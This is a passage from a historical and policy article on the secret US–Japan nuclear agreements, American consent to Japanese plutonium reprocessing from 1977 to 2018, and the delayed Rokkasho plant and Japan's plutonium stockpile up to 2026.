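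In place of the Record of Discussion, the government cited an "oral understanding" between Fujiyama and MacArthur. This understanding, which the government put in writing only in 1968, left out the clause on warships. Ministers then insisted for decades that no other document on prior consultation existed, which the panel called a plain lie.

### The Okinawa minute of 1969

The Americans wanted a written promise on Okinawa. They had about 1,300 nuclear weapons there in 1967, and Satō wanted the island back without them. In May 1969 President Nixon privately decided to consider removing the weapons at the end of the talks. He first wanted the other issues settled to his satisfaction, and the right to store nuclear weapons on Okinawa in an emergency and move them through it. His administration also wanted Japan to limit its textile exports, and withheld an answer on the weapons while it pressed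 for those limits.

Satō bypassed the Foreign Ministry by using a private emissary, Wakaizumi, who had advised in 1964 that Japan should keep a latent ability to arm. Wakaizumi dealt with Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, under the code name "Mr. Yoshida". On 6 November Satō told Wakaizumi that he wanted no special agreement on nuclear weapons, but after thinking it over in silence, he authorised one. Wakaizumi persuaded Kissinger to change "prior notice" to "prior consultation". In return, Kissinger added that the United States "would anticipate a favorable response".

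Nixon and Satō signed the minute in Washington on 19 November 1969. Their aides had agreed that Nixon would invite Satō into a small room beside the Oval Office to look at works of art. The minute covers the return of nuclear weapons to Okinawa in a "great emergency", their passage through the island and the upkeep of existing storage sites, including Kadena and Henoko. Satō promised to meet these requirements "without delay" once Washington consulted him. Each man was to keep one copy in his office.

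The public communiqué of 21 November preserved the American position on prior consultation. A careful reader could infer that Washington might one day ask to bring the weapons back, but not that Satō had already agreed. Six weeks before signing, he had told his officials that it had been a mistake to include "not permitting introduction" among the three principles.

### Disclosures and denials

Gene La Rocque, a retired American rear admiral, told Congress in September 1974 that US ships able to carry nuclear weapons did carry them, and did not unload them before entering foreign ports such as Japan's. His testimony nearly led Japan to change its policy. Ōhira, by then finance minister, wanted the government to openly exempt brief port calls from its ban on the "introduction" of nuclear weapons, a word an aide several times heard him muttering to himself. Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka asked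 President Ford for help in November and found him receptive, but Tanaka resigned within weeks and Miki's new cabinet dropped the idea.

Miki's foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, explained the decision to the American ambassador, James Hodgson, in March 1975. He said that if Tokyo admitted a change, the Japanese public would physically prevent American ships from entering Yokosuka and Sasebo. Hodgson referred to a "secret disagreement" between the governments and wondered how long they could keep it vague. When an interviewer asked Miyazawa about the secret pact years later, he replied that he did not know and that no other answer was possible, though the National Institute for Defense Studies, the defence ministry's research arm, points out that he did know.

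In May 1981 Reischauer himself told the Mainichi Shimbun that port calls by nuclear-armed ships fell outside prior consultation. The government dismissed this as the remark of a private citizen. In a Yomiuri poll the following month, 77 per cent of respondents did not believe the government was keeping nuclear weapons out; in an Asahi poll, 80 per cent did not. By then few people believed the denials, but they still let both governments avoid acting on the truth.

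Wakaizumi described the Okinawa minute in a 1994 book and printed a photograph of a draft. Some doubt remained, because the draft had spaces only for initials and he said the leaders had signed their full names. In 2000 Tetsuzō Fuwa, the Communist Party's leader, confronted the government in the Diet with the contents of the Record of Discussion, which he had taken from an American document. The government answered that no secret pact existed and that it did not intend to investigate.

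### The inquiry of 2009–10

The Democratic Party of Japan defeated the LDP in 2009, and its foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered an investigation on 16 September. Ministry officials searched 4,423 files, 466 of them from the embassy in Washington, and found two apparent copies of the Record of Discussion. The ministry released 331 documents and, in its summary of March 2010, attributed the trouble over ships to the two governments' differing understandings.

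Shinichi Kitaoka, a professor at the University of Tokyo, led the outside panel that reviewed this work. The panel interviewed former officials, used American archives, and drew conclusions where decisive documents were missing, which the ministry's own team had declined to do. It defined a secret pact in the narrow sense as an undisclosed written agreement that gives up important rights or adds important burdens beyond the published ones, and in the broad sense as a tacit understanding that differs from the published agreements in equally important ways.

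| Alleged pact | What the panel found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Port calls by nuclear-armed ships, 1960 | No agreement on what "introduction" meant, but a tacit one not to press the question, which hardened after 1963 | Secret pact in the broad sense |
| Combat from Japanese bases in a Korean emergency, 1960 | An unpublished minute allowed US forces to respond at once to an attack on UN troops, if necessary without consultation; in effect it lapsed after Satō gave a public assurance in 1969 | A document with the character of a secret pact |
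| Return of nuclear weapons to Okinawa, 1969 | The minute went little beyond the communiqué, and Satō seems not to have passed it on | Not necessarily a secret pact |
| Cost of restoring Okinawan land, 1971 | Japan quietly covered $4 million that the United States was officially to pay | Secret pact in the broad sense |

The National Institute for Defense Studies classes the Korean minute as a secret pact in the narrow sense, which fits the panel's definition.

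The panel complained of unnatural gaps in the files. It cited, without confirming, a newspaper report that officials had ordered the destruction of related papers before a freedom of information law took effect in 2001. Kazuhiko Tōgō, Fumihiko's son and a former head of the ministry's Treaties Bureau, told the Diet on 19 March that he had given his successor 58 documents on the matter in five red file boxes (The Japan Times, *Holes in diplomatic history*, 2010). The Foreign Ministry never had a copy of the Okinawa minute because Satō had kept his at home. Newspapers reported in December 2009 that his family had it, fully signed.

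### Objections to the verdicts

The Japanese Communist Party thought the panel had been too lenient about the ships. In its *JCP chair issues statement on govt report regarding Japan-U.S. secret pacts* (2010), the party's chairman, Kazuo Shii, argued that the Record of Discussion was itself the secret agreement. Elsewhere he said the government was cautious because admitting this would require it to ask Washington to abandon the agreement (Japanese Communist Party, 2010). The National Security Archive, an American research group that obtains declassified documents, likewise treats the record as an agreed interpretation that allowed transit.

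The panel argued persuasively from the text that Clause 2C also covers the deployment of American forces and their equipment in general. If the clause exempted nuclear weapons on ships, it would also have exempted a small ground unit arriving with nuclear weapons, and the consultation arrangement would have been pointless. An American government study from the 1960s, which drew on MacArthur's testimony, also concluded that the governments had reached "no specific understanding" on the ships.

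New evidence has since favoured the critics. Zee News reported that a document found after the panel finished contradicted the panel's account of what Kishi knew in 1960. South China Morning Post's *Did Tokyo secretly allow US warships carrying nuclear weapons* describes how Takashi Shinobu, a historian at Nihon University, spent two decades researching American records of the 1958–60 talks, and it treats his findings as confirmation of a bilateral agreement. If that is right, Japanese leaders knowingly gave way in 1960 rather than in 1963. This affects Kishi's reputation more than the practical outcome, because either way Japanese leaders knew for most of the period and said otherwise.

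The Okinawa verdict is harder to defend. The communiqué left Washington free to ask, but the minute went much further by committing Satō to say yes. The minute was also written, signed and undisclosed, as the panel's narrow definition requires. Satō did not pass it on to his successors, which is a reason to doubt that it bound them but has little bearing on whether he had made a secret pact. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov’t policy shift* reports that Okada himself said this one could also be seen as secret.

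The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Politics of Well-Known Japanese “Secrets” Risk American Nuclear Umbrella* made the opposite complaint, that the inquiry endangered American deterrence over agreements people had known about for decades. The US government expected no serious harm to relations and maintained that it had kept its agreements, but would not comment on the weapons, according to AFP's *Japan's new government lifts lid on US nuclear pacts* (2010). In Hiroshima, Sunao Tsuboi, the head of a survivors' federation, said the Japanese government had deceived its people (Masuda, *Anger expressed at confirmation of secret nuclear pacts*, 2010).

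### A pledge nobody could check

Akagi admitted in 1981 that Japan had no authority to inspect American ships and could only trust the Americans. IAEA inspectors could look for signs that Japan was breaking its promise not to build a bomb, but nobody could check its promise to keep American nuclear weapons out, because the Americans would not disclose where the weapons were and the Japanese government preferred not to ask. The pledge therefore influenced ministers' statements more than it influenced whether American ships carried nuclear weapons.

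The promise seems to have held up better on land than on ships, because a nuclear base would have been hard to hide. The panel found no sign that the United States had permanently based complete nuclear weapons on the Japanese mainland after 1960. It noted claims that the Americans had kept weapon parts without their nuclear components there for about a decade from the mid-1950s, and had brought nuclear weapons to the coast off Iwakuni in 1966.

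The question of nuclear-armed ships became much less urgent in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. So in 2010 Okada could concede that nuclear-armed vessels might have visited before 1991, as Arab News reported, and still promise to uphold the three principles. The Communists objected that the United States could put nuclear missiles back on its attack submarines in an emergency.

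Okada addressed that possibility in March 2010, before the lower house's Foreign Affairs Committee. If Japan's security ever depended on letting a nuclear-armed American vessel make a temporary port call, he said, the government of the day would have to stake its political future on the decision and explain it to the public. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), a Jiji Press report, cites his answer because the government was considering writing its substance into security policy. In June 1981, a month after Reischauer's interview, Foreign Ministry official Takakazu Kuriyama had already recommended in an internal memorandum that Japan keep the principles but tell the public that the government would make the final decision if the nation's survival were at stake. His superiors did not take the advice, and no foreign minister said much the same thing in public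 until Okada did in 2010.

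## How the United States came to consent to Japanese reprocessing, 1977–2018

The United States has a say in what Japan does with its plutonium because American uranium or American reactors produced much of it. A country that sells nuclear fuel can attach conditions, known as consent rights, that still apply after a reactor has used the fuel. Under the present US–Japan agreement, these rights can also cover plutonium made from uranium that the United States never sold, if a Japanese utility irradiated the uranium in an American-supplied reactor. In 1980 Gerald Oplinger of the National Security Council staff estimated that the United States controlled virtually all the fuel for Japan's reprocessing plant and more than half the fuel that new plants in France and Britain could reprocess. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) includes his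 memorandum.

Japan's reprocessing rights were narrower at first. Under a 1968 agreement with the United States, a Japanese plant could reprocess American-origin fuel only after the two governments had jointly determined that safeguards at the plant would be effective. Japan also had to ask the United States before sending spent fuel to France or Britain.

### The dispute over Tokai, 1977

Japan completed its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo, in 1977. In the late 1960s the United States had urged Japan to build it, according to the State Department's 1980 briefing paper *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*. But after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor, Washington became much warier of reprocessing anywhere. In February 1977 an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat in Austria that,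 contrary to common belief, plutonium from ordinary power reactors would work in a weapon. Fumihiko Tōgō, by then ambassador in Washington, cabled the warning to Tokyo, according to The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013).

President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. He also proposed an International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a joint study of ways to run nuclear power without giving countries access to weapons material, and wanted other governments to pause reprocessing during the study. Yet on 7 April 1977 he told reporters that countries such as Japan and West Germany had "a perfect right to go ahead and continue with their own reprocessing efforts". Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* shows that Japanese negotiators soon reminded Carter's officials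 of this statement.

Carter's policy assumed that no reprocessing plant could be adequately safeguarded, because a government that had separated plutonium could always end the inspections. Washington would contradict that policy if it found that safeguards at Tokai would be effective, but refusing would keep an ally's finished plant idle. The Japanese argued that the 1968 agreement allowed the United States to judge the safeguards but not to demand a different plant. They also complained of discrimination, because West Germany and other members of the European Community could reprocess American fuel without asking permission. In their *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) privately conceded the legal point, writing that American rights "relate exclusively to judging safeguards effectiveness at Tokai".

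Prime Minister Fukuda called the plant a "life and death issue", and his party faced an upper house election. A joint team of experts spent two weeks in Japan examining fourteen ways to run it. The State Department then gave Carter three choices:

- Run the plant as designed with a limited amount of fuel, as a trial of improved IAEA safeguards. This would cost about $15 million and delay the start by up to six months.
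- Run it as designed for about 70 tonnes of fuel, then begin experiments with coprocessing, which leaves the plutonium mixed with uranium. With debt and interest on idle plants, this could cost up to $380 million.
- Permit coprocessing only. This could cost up to $400 million and delay the start considerably.

Smith and his colleagues admitted that few people thought coprocessing added much protection against proliferation, and that none of the alternatives would reliably prevent diversion. Even so, in August Carter chose to let the plant start as designed and experiment with coprocessing afterwards. The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) credits Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador in Tokyo, with changing Carter's mind by warning of lasting damage to relations.

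The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance* sets out Carter's conditions. Japan was to agree publicly that burning plutonium in ordinary reactors was premature, separate only as much plutonium as its advanced reactor research needed, and postpone major moves towards a much larger second plant. At the final talks in Tokyo, Japan won a two-year delay before deciding on coprocessing. In exchange, it put off building a plant to convert plutonium solution into solid oxide, for which it had already paid a West German firm $5 million.

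The settlement of September 1977 let Tokai reprocess 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel. Both governments called it temporary but kept extending it. By November 1980 the plant had processed about 79 tonnes and would reach the limit within months. In January 1981 the outgoing Carter administration allowed another 50 tons in return for Japan taking no steps towards the second plant before June (State Department, 1981).

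That October the Reagan administration let Tokai run at its full design capacity of 210 tonnes a year. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Joint determination for reprocessing of special nuclear material of United States origin* (1981) sets out the terms. Japan promised to mix the plutonium with uranium, but only after separating it, so the plant still worked much as its designers had intended. Japan also said it would continue research on burning plutonium in ordinary reactors, although it had agreed in 1977 that such use was premature. The United States had gained a few years' delay on the second plant and Japanese help in developing better safeguards.

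### The end of case-by-case approval

Congress had meanwhile passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which barred other countries from reprocessing American-supplied fuel without prior approval. The act also reinforced a procedure under which Japan requested permission for each shipment of spent fuel to Europe. Mansfield reported that the Japanese found the repeated requests "rather embarrassing".

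Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nonproliferation, proposed giving close allies with advanced nuclear programmes a general approval lasting several years. He argued that Japan and Western Europe would continue reprocessing anyway, and that Tokai had already given Japan the ability to produce weapons material. He also argued that by obstructing them, the United States would lose influence it needed to get tighter export controls. Another Carter-era paper in the National Security Archive's collection adds that Washington had no consent rights over the European Community and "cannot politically treat Japan less favorably than Europe".

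Oplinger thought this conceded far too much. He predicted that three planned plants in Japan and Europe would produce a surplus of several hundred tons by 2000. Robert Gallucci, of the State Department's planning staff, feared that other countries would doubt the American commitment to nonproliferation. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, complained that he could see what Washington would give up but not what it would require in return. Japan's own Atomic Energy Research Institute had concluded that the country did not need a second plant.

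Smith had a point about American influence, but the sceptics were closer to the truth about demand. The case for so much plutonium depended on breeder reactors, which are meant to produce more fuel than they consume. Japan's breeder at Monju ran for only 250 days in more than twenty years.

Carter lost the 1980 election before his administration could settle the argument. President Ronald Reagan adopted much of Smith's approach in a directive of 4 June 1982, listed by the Reagan Library as NSDD-39. It allowed programmatic consent, meaning one advance approval for a whole reprocessing programme instead of case-by-case approval. Takeda explains that only countries with advanced civil programmes and no proliferation risk were eligible. The two governments had promised to settle permanent terms by the end of 1984 but did not announce a deal until January 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and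 Japan Reach Agreement to Update Nuclear Reprocessing Pact* (1987) described the deal as "blanket consent". Mansfield, still ambassador ten years after Tokai, signed the agreement for the United States on 4 November.

### The terms of the 1987 agreement

Article 5 of the U.S.-Japan *Agreement for Cooperation* allows reprocessing "if the parties agree". Articles 3 and 4 also require agreement on where Japan stores separated plutonium and whether it sends nuclear material abroad. On their own, these clauses would let either government veto these activities. But Article 11 requires the two governments to make separate arrangements that give this consent on a "long-term, predictable and reliable basis".

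The separate arrangement, called the Implementing Agreement, relies on lists of facilities. Annex 1 names the plants where Japan may have its fuel reprocessed, initially Tokai, Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France. Annex 2 covers other sites that hold separated plutonium, and Annex 3 lists the power reactors that may send spent fuel to the plants in Annex 1. Annex 4 contains Japanese facilities under construction or planned.

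To move a new reprocessing plant from Annex 4 to Annex 1, Japan notifies the United States of the plant's owner, location, capacity and purpose. Japan must also confirm that it has arranged safeguards with the IAEA and will keep the plant physically secure. The safeguards must follow a "safeguards concept" that the two governments have already agreed on. The United States then has 30 days to reply, and may only confirm that it received the notice. Washington can therefore bargain over how inspectors will monitor a new plant, but once that is settled, it has no say in whether the plant operates. These terms suited the large second plant that Japan later built at Rokkasho.

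Either government may suspend its advance consent, in whole or in part, to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in a threat to its national security. It may do so only in "exceptional" cases, such as withdrawal from the NPT or a material breach of safeguards. The suspending government must decide at the highest level, consult first, consider the economic harm and keep the suspension as short and limited as possible. A growing stockpile is not among the examples, and Washington would struggle to call it exceptional after consenting to the plants that produced it. A suspension would also have less effect on older fuel, because under Article 13 material already covered by the 1968 agreement would be subject only to that agreement's controls.

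Article 12 lets the United States stop cooperating, terminate the agreement, and require the return of what it supplied and of plutonium produced with it. It can do so if Japan explodes a nuclear device, ends or materially violates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, or breaks the main conditions of the bilateral agreement. It must consult Japan first and pay fair market value for the returned material. Japan has the same rights if the United States uses items covered by the agreement in a nuclear explosion. But Japan would have to hand the material over, and it might well refuse if it had just tested a bomb.

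Article 16 set an initial term of thirty years, after which the agreement continues until either side ends it with six months' written notice. The ban on using the material for explosives or any military purpose survives termination, as do the consent requirements.

### One shipment under both systems

The CIA's *Protection Against Terrorist Threat to Movement of Nuclear Material* (1984) describes a Japanese request, which American officials were considering that summer, to bring home 189 kilograms of fissile plutonium from La Hague. That is more than 23 significant quantities. The table shows the path of such a batch from the reactor to its return to Japan, first under case-by-case approval and then under the programmatic terms that took effect in 1988.

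| Stage | Case-by-case consent | Programmatic consent |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel goes to France | Japan requests approval. The Department of Energy decides with the State Department's agreement, publishes a notice and reports to Congress, which has 15 days of session to react. | Japan needs no new approval if the reactor and the French plant are on the lists. It notifies Washington of the shipment. |
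| Plutonium comes back | Japan needs another approval. The two departments must find that the return would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. Congress has another 15 days. | Japan notifies Washington beforehand and describes the security measures for the journey. |
| Washington has doubts | It can delay or refuse. | It must find grounds to suspend its consent. |

The newer system allowed plutonium to leave France unless Washington intervened, rather than keeping it there until Washington acted. The United States still received information about each shipment, but Congress no longer had a regular opportunity to object.

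### The fight in Washington

The Reagan administration was divided over the agreement. Milhollin's *Testimony* (1988) to a House committee listed the Departments of State and Energy in favour and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Caspar Weinberger, the former defence secretary, against. The commission was particularly concerned about giving advance approval to plutonium plants that did not yet exist. Weinberger wrote to the secretaries of state and energy about the agreement in April 1987, but the Reagan Library lists both letters as classified. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May OK Shipping Plutonium by Sea* reported his department's objections to moving plutonium by sea. The department argued that voyages would be more vulnerable to terrorists and would tie up American warships as escorts.

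In December 1987 fifteen members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and twenty-three of the House Foreign Affairs Committee challenged the agreement. They wanted President Reagan either to renegotiate it or to admit that it did not meet the law's requirements and ask for an exemption. An exemption would have required Congress to pass a resolution of approval. Reagan insisted that the agreement complied, so to block it, his opponents had to get a resolution of disapproval enacted within the review period.

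Dante Fascell, chairman of the House committee, asked for an opinion from the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The reply of 29 February, GAO (1988), concluded that the agreement did not comply with American law. The law required a guarantee that Japan would not reprocess without prior approval, and GAO thought that a single thirty-year approval, which also covered unbuilt plants, left the United States without effective control. The law also required officials to consider above all whether they would have "timely warning", meaning they would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the plutonium into a bomb. GAO doubted that anyone could confidently predict Japan's technical abilities, the quality of safeguards or relations with Washington over thirty years.

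The administration replied that the law did not specify what officials must consider, so they could weigh political and economic evidence as well as technical evidence. It accepted that Japan had enough nuclear material for a bomb and could obtain much of the necessary technology. But it argued that Japan would also have to reassign key people and acquire specialised equipment and production facilities that it lacked, which would give Washington time to respond. GAO agreed that political evidence could help reveal a diversion, but insisted that it could not replace a technical estimate of how quickly Japan could use the plutonium.

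The administration pointed out that Congress could review a new agreement for up to 90 days but an individual approval for only 15. GAO answered that this one review would have to serve for thirty years. The administration also saw no real difference between promising to approve requests that met certain conditions and giving approval for as long as those conditions held. GAO preferred the promise because officials could process each request quickly and Congress would still see it.

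GAO's argument about the loss of oversight was persuasive, but its legal argument was less so. It admitted that the statute did not prohibit advance approval or require a separate review of every shipment. It also accepted the thirty-year consents given to Sweden, Norway and Finland in 1984 and 1985, because those countries still needed American permission to bring their plutonium home. Its conclusion therefore depended on what it thought Congress had intended. The courts were unlikely to settle the question, because in 1985 a federal judge had dismissed a challenge to advance approvals.

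The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 15–3 to reject the agreement, according to Science for Peace's *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Terrorism* (1988), which included research from a group campaigning against the agreement. But on 21 March the full Senate defeated the disapproval resolution by 53 votes to 30, according to Voteview. Japan's parliament ratified the agreement in May, and it entered into force in July.

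The original plan was to fly the plutonium non-stop from Europe over the North Pole. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) put the total at 25 tons over twenty years, although nobody had yet designed a container that could survive a crash. On 20 September the administration asked Congress to allow shipment by sea instead, which the Pentagon had previously blocked, and gave it 15 days to object. That October, the Los Angeles Times reported members' protests that Congress had accepted the agreement on the understanding that the plutonium would go by air. Their complaint supported GAO's concern about oversight, because the agreement had taken effect only about two months earlier.

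### The 2018 extension and American leverage

The agreement's initial thirty-year term ended in July 2018. Neither government had asked for a review, so the agreement continued automatically, as The Japan Times' *Japan U.S. extend nuclear pact Tokyo looks reduce plutonium stockpile* (2018) reported on 17 July. Since then, either government has been able to end it on six months' notice without giving a reason. A new long-term agreement or a major revision would require negotiations and lawmakers' approval, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center. Both governments therefore have a reason to keep the existing agreement, and neither is publicly known to have given notice or formally sought new terms since 2018.

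On paper, the United States gained leverage when the agreement's initial term expired in 2018. Before then, it could withdraw its consent or leave the agreement only in the event of a breach, a Japanese nuclear explosion or an exceptional danger. Now it can threaten to leave simply because it dislikes Japan's plutonium policy. It is less clear what would happen to the advance consent if the United States left. The Implementing Agreement lasts as long as the main agreement, which suggests that the consent would lapse. But the duty under Article 11 to provide long-term consent survives termination, so Japan could argue that it was entitled to a replacement.

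Withdrawing American consent would probably most affect Japan's plutonium stored in Britain and France, which cannot be returned to Japan without that consent. If Britain and France cooperated, the United States could keep the plutonium there even if Japan objected, but it would have much less control over plutonium already in Japan.

There is some evidence of quieter American influence. Two weeks after the extension, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission announced that it would reduce the stockpile. The National Security Archive cites a Reuters report that American and Chinese pressure affected the decision. The timing suggests a link to the extension, but Japan had other reasons to respond to Washington, including its dependence on American defence.

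The terms give Washington little control over routine reprocessing because Washington has already approved it. They give it more influence when Japan wants something new, such as safeguards terms for another plant or a new long-term agreement. But using that influence would risk damaging the alliance, the same concern that made Carter compromise in 1977. The agreement also could not physically prevent Japan from building a bomb. A cabinet that had decided to build one would probably have already accepted a break with Washington, so the threat of losing American nuclear cooperation could influence it only while it was still deciding.

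## The plutonium stockpile and the Rokkasho plant, 1993–2026

The large reprocessing plant that the United States approved in advance in 1988 has still not opened. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), which the electric utilities set up and largely own, began building it in 1993 at Rokkasho, a village in Aomori Prefecture at the northern end of Japan's main island. The company planned to finish in 1997. The plant has separated plutonium only in trial runs. More than nine-tenths of Japan's 44.4 tonnes of plutonium came from other plants, mostly in Europe.

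### Where the plutonium came from

In the 1970s, Japan's utilities expected to need plutonium for breeder reactors. The plant at Tokai was too small to reprocess the spent fuel from the country's growing number of reactors, so the utilities signed reprocessing contracts with the state-owned companies that ran Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France. The utilities still owned the plutonium, and the European plants separated it whether or not Japan had a reactor ready to use it.

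The breeder reactors never created much demand for plutonium. Monju leaked sodium coolant and caught fire in December 1995, the year after it started up, and the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. Joyo, a smaller experimental fast reactor, has been idle since equipment damage in 2007. Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* reported in April 2026 that Joyo's operator would not announce a new restart date until the end of the year or later.

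That left MOX fuel in ordinary power reactors. Japanese utilities began burning it commercially only in 2009, and the whole reactor fleet shut down after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Utilities have restarted 15 reactors since, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), but only four can use MOX: two at Takahama, one at Ikata and one at Genkai. A government table on the revised reprocessing plan gives their combined normal use as 2.1 tonnes of plutonium a year. Actual use has been well below that. Ikata and Genkai had no fresh MOX fuel at the end of 2025, and the utilities plan to load it only at Takahama over the next three years.

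The plutonium in Britain is especially hard to use. The MOX plant at Sellafield closed in 2011, so Britain can no longer turn Japan's plutonium into fuel, while France still does.

### The account at the end of 2025

Japan publishes its plutonium accounts every year, in more detail than the international guidelines require. The Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) gives these amounts for 31 December 2025:

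| Location | Plutonium (kg) | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants in Japan | 3,781 | Mostly MOX powder |
| Fuel fabrication plant in Japan | 3,907 | MOX powder, unfinished fuel and finished fuel |
| Reactors and research facilities in Japan | 2,224 | Mostly fresh fuel |
| Britain | 21,693 | Awaiting fabrication into fuel |
| France | 12,788 | Awaiting fabrication into fuel |
| **Total** | **44,392** | |

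Japan had 9.9 tonnes of its separated plutonium at home and 34.5 tonnes abroad. Nobody separated any Japanese plutonium in 2025, and no Japanese reactor irradiated any. The amount in Japan still rose by 1.3 tonnes, because a French plant made some of the plutonium held in France into MOX fuel and shipped it to Takahama. The amount in France fell to match, so the total did not change. An increase in the domestic stock can therefore be a step towards using the plutonium as reactor fuel.

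Some of the fresh fuel has no obvious use. Chubu Electric holds 213 kilograms of plutonium in unused MOX fuel, but in September 2026 it withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, its only nuclear station, after admitting that it had falsified earthquake data.

The whole stock comes to about 5,550 significant quantities, and the part in Japan to about 1,240. Neither figure is a count of possible bombs, because the unit allows for losses in making a first weapon and does not indicate whether the owner could design one or how well a particular batch of plutonium would work. More than three-quarters of the material is in two nuclear-armed countries and cannot return without American consent, so the domestic figure is more relevant to a Japanese weapons programme, and it is more than any such programme would need.

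Japan has an unusually large stock of plutonium for a state without nuclear weapons. Nine countries follow the international guidelines on reporting civil plutonium. At the end of 2024, Britain had 140.9 tonnes on its territory, France 113.7, Russia 66.1, the United States 49.4 and Japan 8.6. China did not report. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, the other three countries without nuclear weapons, had no significant amounts. The figures for Britain and France include the plutonium they store for Japan.

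### What happens inside the plant

Rokkasho can reprocess up to 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Fuel arrives from the power stations and cools in a storage pool. Machines shear the rods into short pieces, and hot nitric acid dissolves the fuel, leaving the metal tubes behind. An organic solvent draws the uranium and plutonium out of the acid, and further chemical steps separate and purify the two. The plant then mixes the plutonium solution with some uranium solution and dries the mixture into MOX powder, so the final product is never pure plutonium. A second plant next door, still under construction, will make the powder into fuel.

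The acid left behind contains most of the radioactivity. An electric furnace melts it together with glass, and the mixture sets in steel canisters. This final step, vitrification, has caused the most trouble. JNFL began testing the plant with real spent fuel in 2006. It started the vitrification tests on 4 November 2007 and had to stop on 27 December because platinum and similar metals had settled in the furnace, according to the newsletter of the campaign group Mihama no Kai (2025). Furnace problems halted testing for about three and a half years in all. JNFL reported in 2013 that it had fixed them.

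After Fukushima, Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) and wrote much stricter safety standards, and JNFL applied for a review under them in January 2014. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it emerged in 2017 that the company had failed to inspect part of the site for 14 years and that nearly a tonne of rainwater had poured into a building with an emergency generator. The NRA approved the basic design in 2020 and then began reviewing the details. By July 2024 the plant was about 99 per cent built, by Aomori Prefecture's figures, and JNFL had completed about 96 per cent of the trial programme. Most of the remaining work was proving that the plant would withstand earthquakes, tornadoes, fires and floods.

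### Twenty-seven postponements

In August 2024 Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited postponed completion of the Rokkasho plant for the 27th time, to fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, noted the Nuclear Regulation Authority's worry that the schedule was driving decisions about the project.

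The new schedule soon slipped too. JNFL had expected to finish explaining its design by November 2025 and obtain approval by March 2026, leaving a year for inspections and other work. Naohiro Masuda, its president, blamed a gap between what the company thought it needed to explain and what the regulator wanted to know. In May, Jiji Press's *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quoted Aomori's governor, Soichiro Miyashita, as saying that completion "will definitely be delayed". The central government's spokesman maintained that the deadline had not changed.

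JNFL finished the explanations on 8 June. It then needed three to four months to prepare an amended application, according to its progress report for that month. By 28 July it had filed 44 of the 56 supporting documents on ground conditions and earthquakes, according to JNFL's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* ("Progress towards completion of the reprocessing plant", 2026). The utilities were sending about 30 extra staff to help. At a review meeting on 7 September, the NRA told JNFL to continue preparing the application and to clarify its plans for inspections and a test run. Less than seven months then remained for work scheduled to take a year, and the NRA had not yet approved the design.

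In June JNFL still said that it would meet the target. Governor Miyashita had asked for a realistic new schedule, Kyodo News reported on 3 July. In August the company promised to tell Aomori and Rokkasho promptly if it had to revise the schedule, but by early September it had not given a new date. Its record is a reason to side with the governor. In September 2023 Masuda conceded that the safety review would be hard to finish that year but insisted that the plant could still be completed by mid-2024. Suzuki (2023), in *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga*, called this another "wishful plan", and the company abandoned the date eleven months later.

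The plant could be complete without separating plutonium. JNFL defines completion as when the regulator confirms that the plant is fit for use, and the start of operation as when the plant begins shearing new spent fuel. JNFL had planned to process the liquids left over from its earlier tests between those two points, but this summer it decided to start before completion to reduce the hazard of storing them. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said on 29 July that vitrifying the waste before completion was unnecessary, according to a briefing published by Friends of the Earth Japan (2026).

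The furnace is also still in doubt. JNFL wants to check it for leaks with simulated waste before the plant is completed, but to confirm its performance only afterward. A member of Aomori's assembly objected that a plant is complete only once its furnace is known to work. The objection seems reasonable, because the furnace was the part that failed in 2007.

### The 2018 policy and the forecast

Japan has long had a principle of not possessing plutonium without a specific purpose. The principle has done little to limit the stock, because a plan to eventually burn plutonium counts as a purpose. In July 2018 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which advises the cabinet, went further and said that Japan would reduce its stock and not let it exceed its level at the time, about 47 tonnes. The utilities must now publish annual plans for using their plutonium.

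JNFL's provisional operating plan of January 2026 gives the amounts of fuel it could reprocess in each fiscal year. Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) combined this with the utilities' plans to forecast the stock for the first three years:

| Fiscal year | Fuel reprocessed (t) | Plutonium recovered (t) | Planned use (t) | Stock at year's end (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
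| 2027 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 43.6 |
| 2028 | 170 | 1.4 | 0 | 45.0 |
| 2029 | 90 | 0.7 | No forecast | No forecast |
| 2030 | 400 | 3.2 | No forecast | No forecast |

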